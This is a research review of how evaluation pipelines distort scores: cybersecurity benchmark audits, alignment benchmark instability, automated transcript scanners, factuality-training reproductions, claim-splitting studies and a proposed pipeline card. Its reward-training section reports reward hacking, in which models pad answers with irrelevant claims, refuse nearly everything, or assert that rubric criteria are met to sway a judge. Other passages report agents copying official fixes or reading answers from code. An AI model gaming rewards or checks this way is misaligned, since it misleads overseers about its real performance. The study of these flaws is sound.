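Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four models specialized in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they compared the documentation with the released code, ran the pipeline and traced suspicious scores to a cause. They sorted the problems into 15 kinds and checked every benchmark for each kind. They found problems in 34 of the 120 combinations of benchmark and kind, and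 every benchmark had at least two kinds of problem.

RedSage-Bench stops a model's reply at the first line break. This works for a model that answers with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains a line break. Every reply therefore came back empty, and the model scored 0.0%. The auditors removed the stop sequence, raised the reply limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and cut out the reasoning before looking for an answer. The model then scored 85.9%. This gain reflects all three changes, since the old limit might still have cut off many replies if the auditors had only removed the stop sequence.

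SecEval's five-token limit made every GPT-5.4 request fail, and it may also have hurt GPT-OSS, which the auditors ran on their own machines. GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, and five tokens are too few for both. It scored 0.4% with the original pipeline and 72.6% with the auditors' standardized one.

The "ANSWER: X" placeholder in CyberMetric's prompt, which Gemma-4 copied out, also disrupted three other models' answers. Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and Primus-Nemotron for 401, while Primus-Merged continued the instructions instead of answering on 343. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. Berriche and colleagues report the 90.9-point difference as the size of the effect, which assumes that Foundation-Sec would otherwise have matched the median. With a corrected prompt and the rest of the standardized pipeline,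 it scored 85.2%, so the effect was probably closer to 84 points.

Gemma-4 scored 100% on a CTI-Bench task based on only two parsed answers out of 1,000. The task asks models to match a description of a software vulnerability to a standard weakness code. Most of the discarded replies contained text but no weakness code, such as one number repeated many times. Counting them as wrong would have given a score of 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% with the standardized pipeline. Neither way of counting came close to that, because changing the denominator can't correct a score when the outputs contain almost no answers.

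### Typical effects and largest effects

These four cases are extreme. For most models, the same kinds of change had little effect. The table gives the largest and median changes in score, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or match at the start of the reply (RedSage-Bench) | 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Written answers or option probabilities (RedSage-Bench) | 8 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
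| Greedy decoding or random sampling (CyberMetric) | 10 | 40.0 | 1.9 |
| No examples, a few examples, or step-by-step reasoning (AthenaBench) | 10 | 40 | 7 |

The medians are low because only a minority of models show large effects. In the first row, the choice of matching rule changed the scores of six models by less than 2 points and those of the other four by 24.5 to 79.7 points. A developer who tests a pipeline on two or three models could easily miss the problem.

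The auditors also built a standardized pipeline that applied the same rules to all eight benchmarks wherever the tasks allowed and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Average scores rose on every benchmark, by between 1.3 points on CTI-Bench and 32.9 points on CyberMetric. The ten models' CyberMetric scores had originally ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%. With the standardized pipeline they ranged from 85.2% to 96.2%, so most of the original spread came from how the models handled the prompt and the answer format.

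### Changes in rank

After standardization, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.73 on CyberMetric, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU. Cybersecurity models took the first three places in the original MMLU-CS ranking, but the four cybersecurity models ranked sixth, eighth, ninth and tenth in the new one.

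MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of its rank changes. To check, Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times. Across all eight benchmarks, every rank change of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

GPT-5.4 is the exception among the ten, but apparently only because the rank comparison used its repaired SecEval score. With the 0.3% that the released script produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first.

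The standardized pipeline changed both the models' outputs and how a judge read them. To separate the two effects, the auditors applied one simple parser to the old and new outputs. On five of the eight benchmarks, switching to the new outputs changed the models' ranking more than switching from that parser to the judge. Re-scoring the old outputs would therefore have missed much of the change in ranking.

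GPT-5.4 also judged its own answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-graded answers from nine of the models, the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's score fell by only 0.22 points. The new rankings still depend on choices other evaluators could reasonably make differently, such as whether to give partial credit.

### Settings that the documentation did not fix

The eight benchmarks have nine pipeline settings each, or 72 in total. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of these settings (61%) from the documentation. The documentation omitted 36 of the 44, and the other 8 either conflicted with the released code or varied within it. For example, CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling, but its script doesn't set this option. RedSage-Bench's two example scripts use different temperatures and different limits on reply length.

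None of the eight benchmarks documents its stop sequence, the setting that reduced Qwen3.6's score to zero. That was the only undocumented setting in MMLU-CS, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench each had eight.

SecBench was released without a prompt or an answer extractor, so the auditors wrote both to obtain its "original" scores. The average SecBench score rose by 22.1 points after standardization, but part of that rise may reflect how the auditors reconstructed the original setup.

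### From knowledge tests to alignment tests

The eight benchmarks test how well models know and analyse cybersecurity, not whether they are honest or refuse harmful requests. Stop sequences and token limits work the same way in any test, so similar faults could occur in alignment tests. The audit can't show how often they do or how large the effects would be.

The stop sequence that gave Qwen3.6 a score of zero for knowledge could also give it an attack success rate of zero in a safety test, making it look perfectly safe, because an empty reply normally counts as harmless in such a test.

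In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested pipeline settings on five alignment benchmarks. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, three tests of bias or hateful content (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and ToxiGen), and XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They varied the prompt, the sampling, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, and used 48 shared configurations for four of the benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs.

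For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each one scored higher. Their measure of instability is

flip rate = the smaller of the two counts ÷ all configurations

A rate of zero means that no change of configuration reverses the pair's order. On every benchmark, at least one pair had a rate above zero, and on XSTest the three models could rank in any of the six possible orders. A rate above zero is easy to reach, because it takes only one reversal. Each score came from fewer than 300 questions, so two models of similar ability could swap places by chance in some of the 48 configurations.

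On BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, the settings explained at least as much of the variation in written-answer scores as the choice of model did, but on TruthfulQA they explained less.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measured different things. On TruthfulQA, for instance, one compares the probabilities of the full answers, while another compares those of the letters A, B, C and D.

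### Scanning transcripts for flaws

Some benchmarks test agents, which use tools and take many steps to finish a task. A single run can fill millions of tokens, too many for people to read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore had language models scan the transcripts. They wrote scanner prompts for four kinds of flaw:

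- the agent can see the answer;
- a tool or the software environment is broken;
- the agent can succeed by guessing;
- the task doesn't specify the answer format clearly.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rated transcripts from 0 to 3 for every flaw, and a rating of 2 or 3 counted as a flag. People then rated a sample on the same scale. The sample contained extra flagged transcripts because real flaws were rare, so the researchers reweighted the results to represent the full set.

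| Flaw | Scanner | Flawed transcripts flagged | Sound transcripts flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 16% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| Guessable | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 69% |
| Unclear format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 37% |
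| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 was good at detecting guessable tasks, but about five in six of its flags for broken tools were false alarms. These figures are uncertain. People confirmed only ten transcripts with broken tools, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

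The scanners still found real problems. In CORE-Bench, agents must rerun the code behind scientific papers and report details of the results. One task required an agent to run three programs and read the labels off the final graph, but the agent found the labels in the plotting code without running the programs. CORE-Bench also marked "light blue" wrong when the stored answer was "blue". In SWE-Bench-Verified, which tests agents on fixing software bugs, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

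Many false alarms came from missing context. GPT-5.4 flagged missing software packages in CORE-Bench, where installing them is part of the task. In a customer-service benchmark, it flagged ordinary customer messages as leaked information.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check to rule out a common flaw. Suppose 5% of transcripts have the flaw and a human reviewer catches 80% of those. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of catching the flaw in any given transcript, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A scanner that catches half of the flawed transcripts would need to check about 120 for the same result.

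A scanner reads only the transcript. It might detect the empty replies that RedSage-Bench's stop sequence caused, but it couldn't detect that CTI-Bench's scoring code had dropped 998 replies from the total.

### Five factuality methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods for making language models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on responses that an automated system has already ranked or labelled for accuracy. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses during training and a program rewards the better ones. The original papers all reported gains, but they used different models, test questions and metrics.

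The researchers first repeated each of the five methods in its original setup, and none reproduced in full. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave all the resulting models the same tests. VeriScore extracted and checked the claims in long answers, and GPT-4o graded short answers.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, counting only relevant claims as correct | TruthfulQA accuracy |
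|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

Only two improvements over the base model were statistically significant, both on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision, but FAITH had learned to answer in a few words and made fewer than one claim per biography. The other was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's F1@K, which combines precision with a target of K supported claims.

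These results don't prove that the methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and often used less training than the original papers. They trained FactGRPO, for example, for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number.

### Evaluation choices that outweighed the methods

The same responses got very different scores when the researchers changed the evaluation.

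| Change | Effect on scores | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia as evidence instead of web search | Base model's biography precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% | FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the base model to above it |
| Relevance filter | Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions, for models that write long answers | FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO moved above the base model on biographies |
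| K raised from 5 to 29 | Base model's F1@K on biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331 | The order stayed the same |
| A different judge for TruthfulQA | Up to a third of the labels changed; base model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6% | FactGRPO and FAITH stayed far behind |

The evidence source mattered most. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and the rest counted as unsupported. Changing K didn't reorder the models, but raising it from 20 to 23 on biographies and from 19 to 21 on general questions made FactGRPO's one gain statistically insignificant.

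Amatya and colleagues conclude that the evaluation choices changed the results more than any method did. This is true of the methods' gains but not of all their losses. FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, while changing the judge shifted each model's accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

Claim extraction also added noise. When the researchers scored the same responses twice, VeriScore returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Such noise can hide a gain. In a separate test with SAFE, the metric that FactAlign's developers used, two evaluations of one model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. FactAlign's gain in a first, unpaired comparison was 2.7 points, well within that range. The researchers could distinguish a gain of about that size from noise only when they scored both models in the same session on the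 same 190 prompts.

FAITH's precision on general questions rose from 0.101 to 0.781 when the researchers excluded responses without claims. The base model scored 0.618 on the same questions, so FAITH beats it only if those responses are excluded, and even then FAITH made only 0.1 claims per response.

A similar rule explains a gain published in KnowRL, which reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56% after training. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and also found a rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the metric leaves out refusals, and the refusal rate had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model answered 9 of 449 attempted questions correctly, and the trained model answered 2 of 35.

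### When the score is also the training reward

A flawed evaluation gives a wrong score. Using that score as a training reward can do more damage than reporting it as a test result, because the model can learn to produce whatever the flaw rewards.

FactGRPO is the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). It runs VeriScore on each response during training, counts S supported claims out of T, and calculates

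reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that a response without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, which rewards relevance, w is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. In the released settings, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1.

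Suppose a model writes a biography with 10 claims, 4 of them supported. The first term is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding 20 true but irrelevant statements raises it to 24/31, or 0.77, a gain of 0.41, which is far more than the 0.1 the model could lose for relevance. If the model only says that it doesn't know the person, the first term is zero.

Amatya and colleagues found responses like this. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The first term gave this response 0.93. (This model came from a run without the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward gave similar results.)

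They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Their results clearly show that the reward favours irrelevant claims, but not that training taught the model to make them. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 to 0.718, and for every method that produced long responses, about two fifths of those responses contained irrelevant claims.

KnowRL's reward has a different weakness. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

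2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below 2/3, so the model does better by refusing any question it has less than a two-in-three chance of getting right. In four of the researchers' training runs, refusals rose to 97–100%. But they stayed near 0.2% in a run that used the paper's settings and first trained the model on example answers.

The released KnowRL code also contained a parsing fault. It passed responses to the fact checker without the marker that opens the reasoning, which cut the average number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 and left two fifths of the responses with none. The model was therefore learning from a reward that didn't cover much of what it had written. Adding the marker back restored the missing facts but didn't stop the refusals.

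Two studies give stronger evidence that models learn to exploit a judge. Both trained models on rubric scores, which a judge model assigns by checking a response against a list of criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model increasingly wrote that its response met the criteria, even when the response lacked the explanation the question asked for. The judge could still give such responses high scores. Their scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore these claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

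*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge's scores with those of a panel of reference judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts. When it supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts. Training with it reduced the gap between the judge's scores and the panel's, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly marked as met.

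Researchers who train models on VeriScore try to block known exploits. *Only Say What You Know* tests a version of the reward with terms for detail and relevance, to discourage very short answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains some models on pairs of responses, one more factual than the other, that differ in length by less than 10%, so that the models don't just learn to write longer or shorter answers. Neither safeguard would stop a model from exploiting a weakness that nobody had noticed, so a gain measured with the same extractor, evidence source and judge that supplied the reward is weak evidence that the model became more factual.

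### What audits and reproductions can each find

An audit can explain why a score is wrong. Rerunning CyberMetric with Foundation-Sec would have given about 1% again and made the score look reliable. Reading the empty replies and the prompt showed that the placeholder caused the low score. KnowRL's published gain also reproduced, and only a separate count of refusals showed what caused it.

A failed reproduction often doesn't show why the results differ. FLAME reported that its factuality training didn't make the model less helpful. The model's answers won 51.2% of comparisons against a model with ordinary training, but when Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got 37.7%. They had to replace FLAME's reward models, which were never released, and its judge, which OpenAI had retired. They also trained the model only once. Any of these differences could have contributed to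 the lower figure.

Testing whether a training method works requires training a model again, which an audit of a benchmark doesn't do. Amatya and colleagues found that FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points, but when they trained a smaller model with the method, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out some general training data, and the original paper also found a small drop without that data, so the gain probably depends on more than the method's factuality objective.

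Reruns can also reveal differences that are hard to spot in code. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that stores evaluation results in a common format, reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared the scores with the official records question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs used the same recipe but had no questions in common, which a comparison of average scores would not have shown. A change in the order of the data had caused the software to select different examples.

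The hardware used to compute safety scores can also affect them. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audits safety benchmarks for models that process images and text. The researchers, who recorded their predictions before running each analysis, expected scores computed on two GPUs to agree within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases, but they did so in only 37% to 41%.

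## Checks against human labels, and cases where the choice mattered little

Human labels can help show which of two pipelines is closer to the truth, which re-scoring can't do. People read each claim with its evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it. Researchers then count how often each pipeline's verdicts match theirs. Researchers can use such labels to test whether splitting a text into claims makes verdicts more accurate, and whether the verdicts on those claims are right.

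### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

The argument for splitting is that a checker may overlook one false part of a long claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues that if the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third, the support can outweigh the contradiction and the checker accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this pattern among its own errors, with the checker accepting unsplit claims on partial evidence.

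The benefit of splitting a claim depends on how the pipeline combines the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways. In one passage the majority verdict wins, and in another any contradicted part is enough to reject the claim. The majority rule would accept a claim with two supported parts and one contradicted part, which is the mistake that splitting should prevent.

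The stricter rule rejects more true sentences, because every part gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true parts and rejects 90% of false ones, and its errors are independent. It will accept all four parts of a true sentence only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If one of the four parts is false, it will reject the sentence 91% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 86%. If the same checker scores above 86% on whole sentences, splitting them will lower its accuracy.

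*MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether splitting sentences into separate facts helps models check them against source documents, using human-labeled sentences from ten datasets. For GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, splitting sentences into two to four facts raised balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and roughly doubled the cost, from $107 to $212. For seven smaller, specialized checkers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

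*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) varied both the extractor and the checker. It used single claims from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and whole ChatGPT responses (FELM), with a separate evidence search for each extracted claim. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset and checker | No splitting | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
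|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting claims tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On WiCE, MiniCheck lost 3 to 9 points with splitting, while AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing, gained up to 2. Their explanation is that shorter claims are easier to check, but each extra claim adds errors from extraction and the evidence search, and strong checkers benefit less from the easier task.

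One exception to this pattern is GPT-4o-mini, which was the stronger checker on FELM but still gained 2 points of balanced accuracy with VeriScore's prompt. Its F1 score on the same verdicts fell from 71.6% to 69.4%, so whether splitting helped depends on the accuracy measure.

FActScore's prompt produced the most claims and gave the worst result in three of the four rows. Poor splits caused much of the drop in accuracy on FELM. In one test, a language model listed the errors in each set of claims, such as lost context, vague references, needless fragments and changes of meaning, and then revised the claims. This raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without splitting.

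### Evidence that fits each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the evidence explains the mixed results. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators label each part and mark the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours that had a true or false label. The table gives the model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for true and false rumours.

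| What the model received | Without labels for the parts | With human labels for the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 | |
| Parts, each followed by all the evidence | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Parts, each followed by its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 |

The best result is 0.0625 above the result without splitting, but to reach it the model needed both matching evidence and a prompt that said which parts people had judged true or false. Those labels give away much of the answer. With matching evidence but no labels, the model did slightly worse than it did without splitting. The 0.0625 gain is therefore a best case, as Akhter and colleagues acknowledge.

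Real systems have to predict the labels. When Qwen3-14B predicted them, its F1 was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated after each part, compared with 0.564 without splitting. The gain with matching evidence was about as large as the variation between runs.

On MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking dataset with six to ten sources per claim, splitting lowered F1 by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688. Evidence had not been marked for individual parts of these claims, so the model received all the evidence after each part and no labels. This loss and the gain of 0.0625 therefore come from different setups as well as different datasets. Repeating the evidence doesn't always lower F1, since it raised F1 slightly on the rumours.

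These results are compatible if splitting helps only when the checker can judge the parts reliably enough to make up for the extra chances of error. This requires evidence that bears on each part and a checker that has trouble judging the whole claim. GPT-4 already had the right documents and handled whole sentences fairly well, so it gained almost nothing from splitting. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the strong checker lost accuracy because each new claim required another search, which could return the wrong evidence.

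The parts a claim is split into must also be relevant to it. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the disputed figure.

The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged human-written facts into claims containing two, four or more facts and gave them to several small checkers. One 7-billion-parameter model was most confident on claims with two facts, rather than on the single facts that FActScore's prompt aims for. They also trained a small program to decide when to stop splitting, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was on average 0.12 higher than with existing extraction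 prompts.

Most of these studies score a single verdict on a whole sentence or response. FActScore and VeriScore need a list of claims to compute precision, even if splitting doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. The studies still matter for those metrics, because a checker that makes more mistakes on badly split claims will also get the precision wrong.

### Repairing an extractor's mistakes

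In one test, extraction errors hardly mattered. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to veterinary questions by splitting each passage into claims and checking them against the excerpts the answer cites. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to claims that could harm an animal if wrong, such as drug doses.

The researchers read 120 passages, most about a sentence long, and found problems with the claims extracted from 11 of them (9%). Five had slight changes of meaning, three had incomplete splits, two had unresolved references, and one had uninformative claims. The researchers corrected these claims by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. The scores of the 11 passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Both figures are averages of absolute changes, so the overall average score may have changed even less.

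This result is compatible with the large differences between extractors in other studies. Kartáč and colleagues compared one extractor with a corrected version of itself, and 109 of the 120 claim lists stayed the same. SAFE and VeriScore, by contrast, differ in which sentences they extract claims from, so replacing one with the other changes most of the claims in the denominator.

Each passage also came with its own fixed excerpts as evidence, so rewording a claim couldn't change the evidence the judge received. In VeriScore, by contrast, the claim serves as the search query, and a vague claim can bring back results about the wrong person. The extractor's input also included the answer's earlier text back to the last heading, which probably explains why only two passages had unresolved references.

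*MiniCheck* reports a similar result for restoring context. Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own changed at least a third of them in six of seven datasets, yet GPT-4's balanced accuracy stayed at 75.3%. In the DnDScore study, which measured the factuality score itself rather than accuracy, the same kind of rewriting raised the average score by 13 points. *MiniCheck* suggests that models can often guess the missing context when the documents already concern the right subject, and that context would probably matter more when a system must first find the documents.

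In the veterinary study, the choice of judge mattered far more than the extraction errors. Given the same claims and excerpts, Gemini 3.6 Flash's verdicts correlated at 0.78 with those of veterinary experts, while Nemotron 3 Nano's correlated at 0.40. The experts rejected almost half of the claims, but some of the smaller models rejected only about a fifth.

Splitting passages into claims also seemed to help a great deal. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' when it judged separate claims, and 0.46 when it scored each passage in one step. However, the comparison favours splitting, because the experts never scored whole passages. The researchers calculated the experts' scores from their labels on the same claims, using the same formula.

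### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts in their comparison of factuality training methods. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They could see the search results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia. Like VeriScore, they counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence neither supported nor contradicted it.

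VeriScore matched the annotators on 84% of the claims on which they agreed with each other. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so it seems to miss a lot of support that people can find in the same search results.

This could make a model look much less accurate than it is. VeriScore gave the base model's biographies a precision of 35.1%. If the two rates held for all of those claims, the corrected figure would be about 57%, since 0.97 × 35.1 + 0.35 × 64.9 = 56.8. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed biographies with answers to general questions and included more irrelevant claims than the models normally produce.

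The 84% is harder to apply to other claims. The researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and VeriScore is much more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one. At the rates above, its verdicts would match human labels on about 76% of the claims in the base model's biographies, because it rejected most of them.

The audit also suggests that the filter for irrelevant claims is too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision caused by the filter as upper limits.

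### When the annotators disagree

The two annotators gave the same support label to only 78% of the 261 claims they both labelled. VeriScore's 84% agreement leaves out the other 58 claims. Its agreement on all 261 could be anywhere from 66% to 88%, depending on which annotator was right about each disputed claim. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so a better judge might not score much higher against these labels.

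Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. A title can't be true or false, but marking it as supported still raises the model's precision. The agreement figures compare only support labels, so they don't measure how often VeriScore extracts something that isn't a claim.

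Researchers can keep disagreement in the data instead of dropping it. Kartáč and colleagues had three experts label every claim and averaged their answers, so a claim that two of the three accepted scored 0.67. Their experts also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement coefficient of 0.62, which is interpreted like kappa.

Labels in published datasets can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported statements in news summaries from two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree, including all 41 in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

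When both models disagreed with the original label, the final label matched the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Using the final labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Gemini's lead grew from under 2 points to 6, so errors in the original labels had hidden most of the difference between the models.

However, the procedure favoured the models. The reviewers saw each model's explanation and the words it had flagged, but no explanation for the original label. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label: their own, the original label and the two models' answers. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever the models agreed with each other, their answer became the final label. Atasoy and colleagues also didn't review summaries on which the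 models and the original label all agreed, so any mistakes that all three shared remain.

Another way to test a metric is to deliberately add errors to correct answers and see whether its score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, took reference answers to 100 questions and produced four versions of each with increasingly serious errors. For example, they first moved the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and in later versions also changed the year and the country that had ruled the colonies. Scores from a metric that splits answers into claims matched the severity of the errors more closely than scores from judge models that rated each answer as a whole. The metric compared each answer with a correct one, so the result may not carry over to pipelines that must find their own evidence. The test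 also checks only whether worse answers get lower scores, so a metric that rejected a third of all true claims could still pass it.

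## What a standard report of these steps would need to include

Amatya and colleagues could audit 300 of VeriScore's verdicts because they had records of the claims, search results and verdicts. A reader who has only a published score can't do this. Berriche and colleagues end their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks with a list of what evaluators should publish, which they call an evaluation pipeline card.

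### The evaluation pipeline card

The card has nine parts:

- identity: the benchmark, task, split, metric and pipeline version;
- dataset: which questions count, where the questions and labels come from, and the date of any reference source that changes over time;
- prompt: the exact task prompt, system prompt, worked examples, chat formatting and answer instructions;
- inference: the sampling settings, token limit, stop sequences, random seed policy and any limits that the hosting service imposes;
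- extraction: the parser as runnable code, or the judge with its prompt and settings;
- scoring: the metric, the denominator rule, and the rules for partial credit, equivalent names and invalid replies;
- aggregation: how the marks on single questions become the task's score;
- reliability: the settings known to change the score, and how to detect trouble;
- reproducibility: what each run must record, and which changes need new outputs.

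Each task gets its own card, because tasks within one benchmark can use different prompts, parsers and denominators. The model's name, the date and the result go into a separate run record that links to the card. Berriche and colleagues want each card in two forms, one for people and one for software, so that a database can check whether two scores came from compatible pipelines.

They fill in a card for a CTI-Bench task that involves predicting a software vulnerability's severity rating from its description. The prompt instructs the model to put the rating on the final line, but the released parser takes the last rating anywhere in the reply. The card reports that these two rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a rating. The software version field, which would hold the date of the vulnerability database, is marked "null" because the benchmark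 never gave one. An explicit blank is useful because it shows readers that the information is missing.

The example also shows how easily a card can leave something out. The task's score is an average error, and the card includes unparseable replies in that average without giving the error assigned to each. The released code for a similar task in AthenaBench dropped such replies, and giving each one the largest possible error instead lowered scores by up to 85.4 points. The software version of the card shortens the system prompt to a few words and describes the parser as a "pinned semantic extractor". Those entries alone aren't enough to rerun the task, so a card needs to contain the actual prompt and code or link to them.

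### Fields and reasons

The table follows a reply through the pipeline and adds the steps that long answers need.

| Step | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact string for sample items, the template for the rest, and any system prompt | A new separator or option label can change the reply |
| Chat template | Its text or file version, and the program that applied it | Software may omit the markers without an error |
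| Generation | Token limit, stop sequences, sampling settings, replies per item, and how many replies hit the limit | A low limit or a stop sequence can leave nothing to score |
| Segmentation | The sentence splitter and its version, the treatment of line breaks, and the rule that separates reasoning from answer | A splitter can merge list items, and a parser can pick up a rejected answer |
| Claim extraction | Model and version, the full prompt with its worked examples, and the surrounding text it receives | Worked examples can change the number of claims more than instructions do |
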